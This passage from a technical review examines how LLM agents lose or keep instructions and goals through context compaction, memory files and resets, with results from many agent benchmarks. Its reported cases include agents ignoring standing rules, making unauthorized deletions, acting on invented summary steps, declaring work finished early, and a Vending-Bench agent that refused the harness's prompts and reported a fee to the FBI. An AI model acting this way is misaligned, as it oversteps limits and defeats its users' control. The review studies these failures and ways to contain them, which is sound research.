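Protecting the instructions raises s to 1, which lowers the violation rate by (1 − s)·(d − k). With d = 43 percent and k = 1 percent from Chen's keyword check, the formula predicts violation rates of 6 percent for 300-word summaries and 33 percent for 15-word ones, compared with the 7 percent and 28 percent Chen measured.

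Keeping a rule outside the summary helps a lot only if agents would often break the rule when it is missing. Chen's last request was directly for the forbidden action, which made violations frequent when the rule was missing. Santos-Grueiro used neutral requests, such as resolving a support ticket, and found no unsafe action in 90 cases, even though the rule was missing or damaged in some of them.

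Of the instructions that became relevant again in the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, agents broke 29 percent of those the summary had dropped (d) and 19 percent of those it had kept (k). Perfect protection would have lowered the overall violation rate only from about 20 percent to 19, assuming agents broke the rescued instructions as often as the kept ones. Most of the instructions that agents broke were still in the summary, and ten of those were about features to build rather than limits on how to work.

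The benefit may be greater for instructions about how to work. Agents broke 4 of 7 such instructions when the summary had dropped them and 3 of 19 when it had kept them, though the samples are small.

### Instruction files and rules that agents can see

Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file, which the harness rereads from disk after compaction, is the most familiar protected text. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) measured the effect of such a file in 1,650 coding sessions. The file included a rule to begin every new or changed function with a specific comment. Without the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to none of 524 functions. With a 250-line file that had the rule near the top, it added the comment to 68 percent of functions.

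The file clearly worked, but the agent still failed to apply the rule to about a third of the functions, although the rule was trivial and in its context. The length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the position of the rule in it and a contradictory rule in a second file made no detectable difference. The task mattered more, with compliance at 71 percent when the agent built a new dashboard and 45 percent when it reworked an existing sidebar.

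The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6 percent with each additional function the agent wrote, but they hardly changed on one task and fell by 17 percent per function on another. If dilution caused the decline, rereading the file might reverse it. McMillan's sessions had a median of only 14 turns and weren't designed to test this.

Evidence from other projects also shows that agents follow instruction files imperfectly. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria and colleagues (2026) turned instructions from these files into programs that checked the code that agents submitted. Compliance was common but varied by agent and kind of instruction. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, repeating the rule after compaction reduced unauthorized deletions but did not eliminate them.

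Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, "not enforced configuration", and recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of what the model decides. A hook is a program that the harness runs at a set point, such as before a tool call. It is not part of the context, so compaction can't remove it and other text can't outweigh it. A hook could have blocked each deletion in the inbox until the user approved it. But a hook can enforce only rules that a program can check, and a program can't easily check whether an implementation is original.

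### Rules that change during a run

A protected copy of the instructions can keep an agent following a rule that no longer applies. Suppose the instructions limit the agent to editing one folder, and the user later allows it to edit a second. The summary may include this permission, but the protected copy still forbids the edit and is added back after every compaction.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a case in which a memory that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Removing contradicted entries kept the answers accurate. An agent that keeps rules outside the summary needs a similar way to cancel old ones, which means recording who set each rule and who may change it.

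Reading the instructions from a file on disk solves part of the problem, because the user can edit the file and the next compaction will load the new version. But someone has to keep the file current. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) is about agents that follow an outdated instruction file when it conflicts with the code. An agent with permission to edit the file could also change its own instructions.

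After compaction, Claude Code reloads its automatic memory from disk, just as it reloads CLAUDE.md. This memory contains notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions. If one of those notes misstates what the user wanted, the agent will return to the same mistake after each compaction.

Even an exact quotation can change meaning when the text around it is removed. "Leave the second file alone" is clear while the agent can see the list of files, but after compaction the agent may have a different list. Santos-Grueiro calls this misbinding, and found less evidence of it than of rules that vanish or weaken. A harness can reduce the risk by storing the file's name with the user's words.

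## How agents behave after a compaction

An agent can work worse after a compaction even if it keeps its instructions word for word, because the summary replaces its record of what it has done. Most experiments on this keep the original task in the context throughout, so losing the task can't explain their results.

### Summaries compared with deleting old turns

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested compaction on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent does chores in simulated apps, such as refunding a payment. MiniMax-M3 acted as the agent and wrote the summaries, using OpenClaw's compaction method. The system prompt, the task and the latest step always stayed in the context. The agent could look up most facts in the apps again, so losing one from the context did little permanent harm.

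On 147 tasks, the agent did no better with summaries than with the oldest turns deleted when the context budget was 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, it completed 72.8 percent of tasks with summaries and 42.2 percent with deletion. It did best with its full history.

A separate test with 168 tasks, a budget of 4,096 tokens and two runs per task shows how compaction affects reliability.

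| What the agent saw | Average success | Solved in both runs | Solved in only one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7 | 77.4 | 16.6 |
| Oldest turns deleted | 63.7 | 53.0 | 21.4 |
| Summaries, OpenClaw's prompt | 71.4 | 59.5 | 23.8 |

(Percentages of tasks.)

With summaries, the share of tasks solved in only one run rose from 16.6 to 23.8 percent, so compaction made some tasks that the agent used to solve reliably depend on luck, rather than simply putting them out of reach. Summaries beat deletion here only because of the hard tasks, where the agent solved 60.3 percent with summaries and 33.3 percent with deletion. Deletion did slightly better on easy and medium tasks.

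### Two continuations from the same point

To isolate the effect of a single compaction, Min and colleagues restored the apps to their exact state at 590 compaction points. From each point, they let the agent continue for up to five actions, sometimes with its recent steps in full and sometimes with a summary that covered them. This gave 4,640 continuations.

With the summary, about 11 more of every 100 first actions ended in an error. The agent also repeated earlier calls more often, by about 3 in 100 on the first action and by more on the second. Both differences lasted through the fifth action.

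Another experiment measured how much the agent's recent steps still influenced it. At each decision, the researchers sampled 24 possible next actions and compared them with those the agent chose when it had its full history. Their measure, total variation divergence, is 0 when the two sets of actions have the same probabilities and 1 when they have no actions in common.

| What followed the older summary | Divergence from the full history |
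|---|---|
| The recent steps, word for word | 0.149 |
| Nothing, because a new summary had absorbed the recent steps | 0.233 |
| Nothing, and the recent steps were left out | 0.289 |

Leaving out the recent steps raised the divergence by 0.140 compared with keeping them in full, and summarizing them avoided 0.056 of that increase. By this measure, the summary preserved about 40 percent of the recent steps' influence.

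Agents with summaries also often failed to stop when the work was done. An AppWorld task ends when the agent calls a function that marks it complete. The researchers went back to the last decision of runs that had included a compaction and sampled 10 next actions. With a 2,000-token budget, the agent ended the task in 44.6 percent of samples with the summary, 66.6 percent with the full history and 77.2 percent with the oldest turns deleted. The problem was worst on tasks that required no answer, where the agent tended to keep acting or submit unnecessary text.

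### Lost position or a different goal

In the simple model of return, these results look more like an increase in noise than a change in the reference point, m. The agent tries calls that fail, repeats finished work and solves the same task in one run but not another. It still seems to be pursuing the same goal but to have lost track of its progress.

However, errors and repeated calls are signs that an agent has lost its place in the task, and an agent whose goal has changed may show neither. If it sends a friend the wrong list of films, the call succeeds and repeats no earlier one. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss such errors. They also could not tell whether the cause was a summary that omitted information, misstated the agent's progress, or contained the right information in a form that the agent used poorly.

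### Next steps that the summary adds

The follow-up study *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) found failures in which the agent did pursue a changed version of the task. It examined 29 summary prompts from agent software and found that 21 included a request for decisions or next steps, so the model writing the summary had to plan as well as record.

The researchers then ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 90 AppWorld tasks, three times each, with OpenClaw's prompt. They had a judge model check whether each of the 26,881 summary entries had a source in the apps' outputs or in the previous summary. The judge found no source for 3.4 percent of exact identifiers (such as file paths), 67.7 percent of open to-do items, and 86.1 percent of pending user requests.

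These are not error rates, since entries without a source were correct about as often as those with one (90.6 and 92.2 percent) in a labeled sample of decisions and to-do items. The judge missed about a third of the real sources in that sample. The user's task also didn't count as a source, so an entry that only restated it had none. OpenClaw automatically puts the task first among the pending requests, which accounts for roughly half of the entries in that section.

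The researchers excluded 9 of the 44 failed runs because they came from a scenario with a faulty reference solution. In 29 of the other 35, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific entry in the summary. The apps' outputs supported 4 of these entries, contradicted 3, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 22.

Most of these entries changed the request in some way:

- In 15 runs, the summary restated the task with a different meaning. A user wanted to send a friend film titles "as per their request", and the summary turned this into sending the whole list. The agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.
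- In 5 runs, the summary added something to deliver. After a refund, it told the agent to report the transaction, so the agent submitted the transaction number as the answer to a task that expected none.
- In 3 runs, the summary stated something false, such as a wrong payment amount.

The figure of 29 out of 35 probably overstates how often summaries cause failures. After a compaction, an agent bases many of its next steps on the summary whether it succeeds or fails, and the study gives no matching figure for successful runs. The failures were also clustered, with 9 of the 35 in a single scenario. Counting each failure pattern once per scenario gives 15 of 19.

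Still, individual cases show that an agent may follow the summary's interpretation of the user's instructions even when the exact words are in its context. In another task, the user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed the meditation entry to "no". The summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and in two of three runs the agent deleted the line and failed. In the third, it succeeded even though its summary recorded the same decision.

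### From one summary to the next

An invented next step can become part of the reference point because each new summary builds on the previous one. The summary doesn't label which entries came from the apps and which the model inferred, so at the next compaction the model reads the invented step alongside established facts and may copy it forward. The judge in Min and Chen's study also accepted the previous summary as a source, so it could count a copied invention as supported.

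Only 20.5 percent of the decisions and to-do items without a source reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3 percent were still there three summaries later. Each summary contained about four of these items, so the model must have kept inventing new ones. The true percentages may be somewhat higher, because the text comparison could miss items that the model had reworded.

This turnover limits how far the reference point can wander. Suppose each compaction shifts it by a random amount with variance τ², and a fraction c of the existing shift carries over to the next summary. The variance then settles at

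τ²/(1 − c²)

With c = 0.2, that is only 1.04τ². With c = 1, the shifts would add up without limit, as they do when an agent keeps rewriting its own goal. But even when c is small, actions the agent took because of an invented step, such as sending the wrong film titles, remain.

### Removing entries without a source

Min and Chen tested a remedy that, after each compaction, deletes entries without a source and leaves the rest unchanged. They ran it on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work with documents, spreadsheets and email.

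| What the agent saw | AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 78.6 | 73.8 | 75.8 | 72.6 |
| Summaries | 64.3 | 55.4 | 68.4 | 74.7 |
| Summaries after pruning | 73.2 | 62.5 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

(Percentage of tasks solved in all three runs.)

Pruning improved reliability in all four settings, although the smallest gain, 2.1 points, amounts to two tasks. Most of the deleted entries were probably correct, but the original task stayed in the context, so deleting accurate restatements of it did little harm, and the deleted errors could no longer mislead the agent.

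The method also deleted some useful entries. In one task, it removed a note that limited a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the limit again from the task, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed in two of three runs. The results also depended on which model did the checking. When it was the model that wrote the summary, pruning helped in one setting and hurt in the other three.

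When an agent receives instructions over many turns, this kind of pruning could delete the only copy of an earlier instruction unless the judge counted the user's messages as a source. Min and Chen did not test that case.

### Comparing the summary with the agent's next steps

A harness can also check a summary against what the agent does without it. In *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps working from its full history while another process writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary supports the plan and contains the facts behind the agent's latest steps. If not, the harness repairs the summary before using it.

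In one study, about 90 percent of the compaction failures were omissions, and the rest involved invented or altered content. In one case, the user wanted calls to a function removed from one file but kept in another. The agent followed an instruction in the summary to remove the function everywhere, and the tests failed.

In web research, 97 percent of errors affected the first step after compaction. In coding, 60 percent affected the first step, and 88 percent had an effect by the third. Checking the summary raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 points across 12 combinations of model, benchmark and compaction threshold. Writing the summary in parallel without checking it saved time but barely changed accuracy, so the gain came from the check.

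The comparison assumes that the agent was on track before the compaction. If it had already drifted, its next steps would follow the wrong plan, and the judge would approve a summary that preserved that plan.

### Twelve models as summarizers

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well recent models write summaries for another agent to use. It takes 200 tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts and stops one successful run of each after 25, 50 or 75 percent of its steps. The model being tested summarizes the history up to that point in about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continues from the summary and the task instructions, with no more steps than the successful run had left.

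| Model that wrote the summary | Web research | Coding | Office work | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 40.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 32.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| Average of all 12 models | | | | 56.7 |

(Percentage of continuations that completed the task.)

The drop from 100 percent to 56.7 percent overstates the damage from compaction. The step limit came from one successful run, and an agent that solved a task in 30 steps may need 35 the next time, even with its full history. In each type of task, more than 91 percent of failed continuations ran out of steps. The limit is the same for every summarizer, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the size of the drop.

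Average success in web research fell from 52.9 percent after an early compaction to 34.6 percent after a late one, but in coding it rose from 64.0 to 86.1 percent. The summary has to preserve more findings as a web research run goes on, because they exist only in the agent's context, while a coding agent's edits remain in its files.

GPT-5.6 Sol also labeled the errors in the summaries used in failed continuations. Agents repeated completed work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary omitted something important, and acted on an unconfirmed assumption 10.5 percentage points more often when it distorted a goal or constraint. These are correlations among failed runs, but they match the two patterns from AppWorld, where agents redid work after losing their place and acted on distorted versions of their task.

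### Training agents to work through compactions

Developers can also train a model to write better summaries and to work from them. In *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the model works on a coding task until its context is nearly full, writes a summary, and continues from that summary and its two most recent steps. After up to three compactions, it gets one reward based on whether the finished work is correct. This reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries, which are not graded separately for quality.

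A single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which summary to credit. The training method splits the run into segments at each compaction, so without a correction, an early summary would get credit as if the task had ended right after it. *CompactionRL* reduces this credit according to how much the model wrote afterwards.

Training with compaction raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 59.8 to 66.4 percent on 200 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and from 21.3 to 26.2 percent on command-line tasks. Training without compaction raised the rates to only 62.5 and 23.6 percent. Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, has since used the method to train GLM-5.2.

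Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal. After a compaction, their method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to its next actions with the summary and with the full history. It penalizes the summary for the difference and trains the model to act as it would have with the full history. The combined objective is

J = J_task − λ·D

where J_task is the average reward for completing the task, D is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and λ sets how much the divergence counts. With a 32,000-token window, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, from 58.2 to 62.8 percent in web research and from 46.8 to 51.1 percent in bug fixing, compared with training on the task reward alone. The agent also made fewer tool calls.

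Neither study measured whether agents followed standing rules after compaction. In the closest test, Claude Opus 5 scored *CompactionRL* summaries on how well they preserved the task's requirements and constraints. They averaged 4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for those from a model trained without compaction. The test did not measure whether the agent then followed those constraints.

The rewards also allow summaries to omit rules. *CompactionRL* gives no direct reward for keeping a rule in the summary if the tests don't check whether the agent follows it. *RECAP* would penalize losing a rule that the agent had been obeying, because the loss would change the agent's behavior. But the penalty compares the agent's behavior with what it did before compaction, so if the agent was already ignoring the rule, the penalty would favor a summary that let it continue.

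### When losing history might help

A summary could also bring an agent closer to its goal by removing the failed attempts and bad examples that models tend to repeat. There are some signs that less history can be better:

- In AppWorld, the agent recognized that a task was finished more often with the oldest turns deleted than with its full history.
- On OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 solved slightly more tasks in all three runs with summaries than with its full history, though the difference was only two tasks.
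- Kimi K2.7 Code scored 84.5 percent on AppWorld with an improved summary prompt from Min and colleagues, compared with 82.7 percent with its full history and 46.1 percent with OpenClaw's prompt.

The summaries may have helped Kimi by passing on advice about AppWorld rather than by removing misleading history. Min and colleagues' improved prompt contains such advice, including which app holds the user's contacts and how to end a task.

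In *CompactionRL*, the trained GLM-4.5-Air also fixed more of the bugs with compaction (66.4 percent) than with an uncompacted window of 160,000 tokens (61.8 percent). Having more room to work may explain some of the difference, because with up to three compactions of an 80,000-token window, it could use as many as 320,000 tokens in total.

Compacting more often has had mixed effects. In the *Slipstream* experiments, without the check on summaries, Qwen3.5-9B solved 23.4 percent of coding tasks when compaction began at 4,000 tokens and 20.4 percent when it began at 8,000. But Seed-OSS-36B solved 29.6 percent at 4,000 tokens and 38.0 percent at 8,000.

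None of these experiments began with an agent that had drifted from its goal. A direct test would compact the history of such an agent and measure whether it returned to its goal sooner than one that kept the full history. The summary might help by removing dozens of examples of the wrong behavior. But it might also list that behavior under "Decisions", which would give the agent a reason to continue it.

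## Starting again with an empty context

A summary can preserve an agent's mistakes along with its progress. A reset removes the summary too and starts a new session from the original instructions. But the files the agent changed and the notes it wrote remain, and they can also mislead the new session.

### What each kind of reset keeps

| Kind of reset | What it erases | What it carries over |
|---|---|---|
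| Full restart | The whole history, including anything the user said later | The original prompt, and changes to files unless the harness undoes them |
| Restart with a handover note | The history | The prompt, the note and the changed files |
| Loop with a fixed prompt | The history of each pass | The prompt, the changed files and any plan or progress notes among them |
| Helper agent | The helper's history, once it finishes | Its report and its changes. The main agent keeps its own context |

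In a loop, a script starts one session after another with the same prompt, and the agent in each session works out from the files what is left to do. *Long-running Agents* describes a version with three files: one for the plan, one for progress notes and one for rules that the agents add to as they work.

With helper agents, the main agent never restarts. It writes a task, and a helper does it in a separate context. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, set this up. Each helper works on its own copy of the code and writes a single handover when it finishes. The helper starts with a clean context, but the main agent sets its goal, so a main agent that has drifted will hand out the wrong tasks.

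### How restarts limit drift

If the harness resets the agent every k steps, nothing pulls the agent back between resets, and nothing carries over, the variance reaches kσ² just before each reset and then drops to zero. With k = 100, the standard deviation never exceeds 10σ. Without resets, it would reach 100σ after 10,000 steps.

Suppose that a share c of the displacement survives each reset, in files, notes or half-finished work. The formula for reminders applies with c in place of r, so the variance just before a reset settles at kσ²/(1 − c²).

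| Share that survives, c | Spread at the start of a session | Spread at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 23 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

(Multiples of the noise of one step, with a reset every 100 steps.)

If 30 percent of the drift survives a reset, an agent that ends one session 10 units off its goal starts the next one 3 units off. If it drifted no further in that session, it would start the one after that 0.9 units off. The peak drift hardly changes, but each new session starts with some drift left over from the last.

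This assumes that each new session removes 70 percent of everything it inherits, including old damage. If each session instead leaves 30 percent of its own new drift in the files and nobody repairs it, every 100-step session adds 0.3² × 100σ² = 9σ² to the variance of the accumulated damage. After 100 sessions, the spread is 30σ. That is less than the 100σ of a run without resets, but it still grows without limit.

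Resets can also fail if errors lead to more errors. With φ = 1.05, a displacement grows 3.4-fold over 25 steps. A reset that removes 70 percent of it leaves slightly more than the session started with, so if sessions last longer than about 25 steps, the agent starts each one further from its goal than the last.

### A note with the wrong goal

A misstated goal does a different kind of harm. Suppose the agent that has to fix a payment bug without changing anything outside one folder finds during the first session that the bug involves some shared code. In its handover note, it writes the goal as "fix the payment bug and clean up the shared code". If this goal is four units from the original, the reference point m is now 4.

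The second session starts with an empty context and zero displacement. With φ = 0.9, its expected displacement after n steps is 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 2.6 after 10 steps and 3.7 after 25. With a stronger pull, φ = 0.5, it reaches 3.9 after five steps. Another reset with the same note returns the displacement to zero, and its expected value then rises in the same way.

Putting the user's exact request next to the note helps only if the agent gives the request priority. After compaction, agents sometimes followed a summary's version of the task even though the exact request was still in the context.

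### Giving a fresh model the complete instructions

The best evidence for restarts comes from controlled tests on conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 15 models scored 39 percent lower on average when they got their instructions in pieces than when they got them all at once. A fresh model given the same pieces together in one message reached 95.1 percent of the score achieved with the full instructions. If a conversation has gone wrong, the paper recommends asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then starting a new conversation with the result.

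Some of the benefit may just come from trying again. In the piecemeal conversations, good and bad attempts at the same task differed by about 50 points, so a second attempt had a fair chance of going better anyway. The experimenters also put the single message together from the original pieces. They did not test messages put together by a model that had already gone wrong.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested an automatic version. A separate model reads only the user's messages and writes a complete description of the task. It then compares the assistant's earlier work with that description and lists what was right. The harness replaces the conversation with the description, the list and the user's latest message.

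| What the assistant saw | Database queries | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 56.1 | 83.0 |
| A faithful summary of it | 48–53 | 79–80 |
| The rebuilt task description | 75.7 | 92.0 |

(Percentage of tasks solved by gpt-5.4-mini, on 107 database tasks and 100 coding tasks.)

The summaries did no better than the full conversation because they repeated its errors. When the summarizer wasn't told to look for errors, it flagged none in 340 summaries. Deleting all the assistant's messages also helped, with 69.2 percent of database tasks solved. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) likewise found that deleting a model's earlier replies partly restored its performance. In some conversations, a detail the model invented early on led to a wrong answer several turns later.

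The advantage disappeared when the assistant had to use tools. In simulated support calls about phone problems, deleting the assistant's messages also deleted the results of its diagnostic checks. With each of three models, the assistant repeated the same lookups until it ran out of steps, and it solved nothing. Resets that kept a record of the checks succeeded 58 to 72 percent of the time, but keeping the full history still scored 7 to 12 points higher. With 19 tasks and three runs each, that gap could be due to chance. A long-running agent is more like this support assistant than like a chatbot that gets its task in pieces.

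Training may also make some restarts unnecessary. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced the drop on math problems, measuring it at 31 percent or more, and recovered 75 to 100 percent of it by training the models.

### Resetting after a planted error

No published experiment appears to have deliberately pushed a long-running agent off its goal and then compared a reset with keeping the full history. In the closest test, from *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, experimenters planted one false and one true statement in the assistant's side of a conversation. Across 126 conversations, the reset removed the false statement 97.6 percent of the time. In cases where the false statement had been shown to do harm, accuracy fell while it was present and recovered after the reset.

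But the reset usually removed the true statement as well. In another test, the reset kept only 5 of 66 passages that the assistant had written by itself, and none of the useful ones. Most of those passages made little difference either way, and a few did most of the harm. The reset therefore worked by discarding nearly everything rather than by finding the errors.

*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) deliberately polluted 30 programming conversations and had the model continue in a separate branch. Branching cut the context by 58.1 percent but improved overall answer quality by only 2.5 percent.

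The closest evidence for agents comes from the simulated investment fund, where emptying the context removed most of the effect of a longer profit phase. But those agents had been following instructions, so the test doesn't show how a reset affects an agent that strayed on its own.

In a 2026 talk on Vending-Bench, a simulated business run by an agent, Petersson described copying a real agent's history and surroundings at a chosen moment and replaying what came next 25 times per model. An experimenter could run the missing experiment by doing the same with an agent that had drifted, letting some copies keep their history while others started over.

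### Who writes the handover note

An agent that has drifted is a poor choice to write the note for its successor. *Agentic Context Management* tested letting the model that writes out the task also see the assistant's earlier replies. The share of problems solved fell from 80 to 40 percent in math, from 53 to 11 percent in code and from 32 to 8 percent on database queries. In math and code this was worse than leaving the conversation alone, where the share solved was 60 and 16 percent. Telling the model to rely only on the user's requirements did not close the gap. These are single runs on about 20 difficult problems per task, but the drops are large.

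Similar errors occur in notes that a model updates over time. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrote its stored lessons, and small mistakes built up. Stopping it from rewriting old entries raised performance by 6.8 points. Hiding the old entries from it as well, so that they couldn't influence new ones, raised performance by 26.8 points.

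*KEEPER* (2026) describes a run in which an agent's memory placed it in the bathroom and listed a pot as containing an unknown substance, when the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. One update corrected the room but not the pot. Later the memory had the wrong room again, although nothing in the surroundings had changed.

Notes can also record a suggestion as if it were a decision. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored about their conversations. Between 86 and 100 percent of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged appeared as confirmed facts. If an agent proposes to tidy up the shared code and the user doesn't reply, the agent may read in its next session that the user agreed.

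All this favors building the note from the user's messages and the current state of the files, without access to the previous note. But some facts, such as which fixes the agent has already tried, exist only in its history.

### Errors that outlive the session

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent can carry over through memory files alone. In the experiment, 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with no assigned task. Every hour, the harness emptied the context and returned every object on the island to its original place, so only the agents' own files survived.

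One agent recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed, and corrected this only when it happened to try again at a different height. Another never wrote down how to combine a jump with a forward move and never reached a raised platform in 30 hours, while the 12 agents that recorded the technique used it. When the researchers later tested the agents on set tasks, deleting a false belief from the files improved performance, and deleting a useful technique worsened performance on the task that needed it. The agents themselves rarely deleted anything from the files.

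A stored belief about the world can keep an agent off course, just as a stored goal can. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stores "API X failed" after a few timeouts. The agent then avoids the API in later sessions and never finds out that it works again.

Deleting a false entry may not be enough if the agent has already acted on it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compares agents that kept different things between tasks. It describes a loop in which a faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, and a model then derives the same rule again from the record of those actions.

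| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 |
| Records of past attempts | 54 |
| Rules and lessons drawn from them | 49 |
| Both | 49 |
| Records, with new advice written for each task and then discarded | 60 |

(Percentages, averaged over three benchmarks and three models.)

On average, agents did better with any kind of memory than with none, so a reset that erases everything hurts performance. Storing rules alongside the records did worse than storing the records alone. The last method also learned when to write advice and what kind, so its lead doesn't come only from discarding the advice. The evidence that faulty rules lead to more faulty rules is a correlation between earlier and later rules.

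### What developers report

Anthropic and Cursor have both used resets in long coding runs. Neither has published a comparison of the same agent with and without them.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a first session that sets up the project and later sessions that each leave clear records for the next. A summary with the same title lists what went wrong without this structure. In some sessions, the agent ran out of context halfway through a feature and left broken, undocumented code. In later sessions, it saw that a lot of work had been done and declared the whole project finished.

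In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Resets with a structured handover fixed this, but compaction didn't. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have the problem, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and relied on compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

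The problem here was agents stopping early, so this doesn't show that newer models can do without resets. An agent can work to the end of a run and still be working on the wrong thing.

Cursor's reports address drift more directly. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes hundreds of agents that built a web browser over about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. After each cycle, a judge model decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin concluded that the system still needed "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision". The follow-up adds that some agents in this design went in unproductive directions and could not correct themselves until the next cycle.

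Cursor later removed the judge. It had the agents rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, summarize when their context was full, and follow reminders to check their direction. Since Cursor changed several things at once, we can't tell from its experience how much the fresh starts contributed.

Its agents also followed their instructions closely even when the instructions were poor. The first browser had a design that could not grow into a full browser, and Lin blames the original specification. Resets would not have helped, because every new session would have read the same specification.

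In a later run, the code was badly broken after a major restructuring, and the agents got it working again within days. So agents can repair damage in files, at least when something exposes it, such as a compile error. A working change in a forbidden folder produces no error, so nothing prompts an agent in a new session to undo it.

### A business that forgets its past

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests what happens when an agent loses its history gradually. In the original version, the agent ran a vending machine and saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes.

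Every model had runs that collapsed, often well after old text had begun to drop out of the context window. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its window filled. Across nine models, the day the window filled and the day sales stopped were barely correlated (0.167). When the researchers varied GPT-4o mini's window between 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, agents with larger windows did worse, though each setting had only five runs.

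Many collapses began with a false belief. The agent assumed that an order had arrived, failed to stock the machine and then tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed and reported its $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. It repeatedly refused the harness's prompts to continue its mission. A sliding window always keeps the latest messages, and by then those were all about the supposed closure. A full reset, which nobody tried, would have removed them.

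One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered without a reset. It had given up, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made more sales.

Notes did not help much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never read them. These models are old. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor benchmark that runs for a full simulated year. Its main score is an average over five runs, which doesn't show whether an agent strayed from its task and returned to it.

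### Later corrections and orders to stop

A full restart returns the agent to the original prompt, which may no longer match what the user wants. If the user said after two hours that the agent must leave the customer database alone, a restart erases that message, and the agent works toward an outdated goal. *SeDT* (2026) makes a similar point about chats, where starting a new conversation doesn't solve the problem if the user gives their requirements gradually.

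An order to stop is the most serious instruction to lose in a reset. If the order exists only as a message in the context, a loop that restarts the agent with its original prompt will set the agent to work again. The harness therefore has to enforce the order by ending the loop and blocking new sessions until the user allows them. It also has to stop any helper agents, which never saw the message.

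An agent that loses its history may also repeat actions that can't be undone. For example, it may pay an invoice a second time unless it checks the account first.

A permanent log can preserve information that a reset removes from the context. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system in which the harness records every event in a log outside the context, and a new session can look up any part of it. The agent may not search the log if nothing in its new context shows that information is missing, so the harness could also copy all of the user's messages from the log into each new context.

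Even an exact copy of a message can mislead without the text around it. An agent starting a new session could take "Yes, go ahead" as permission for whatever it plans to do next, so the harness has to keep each approval together with the request it answered.
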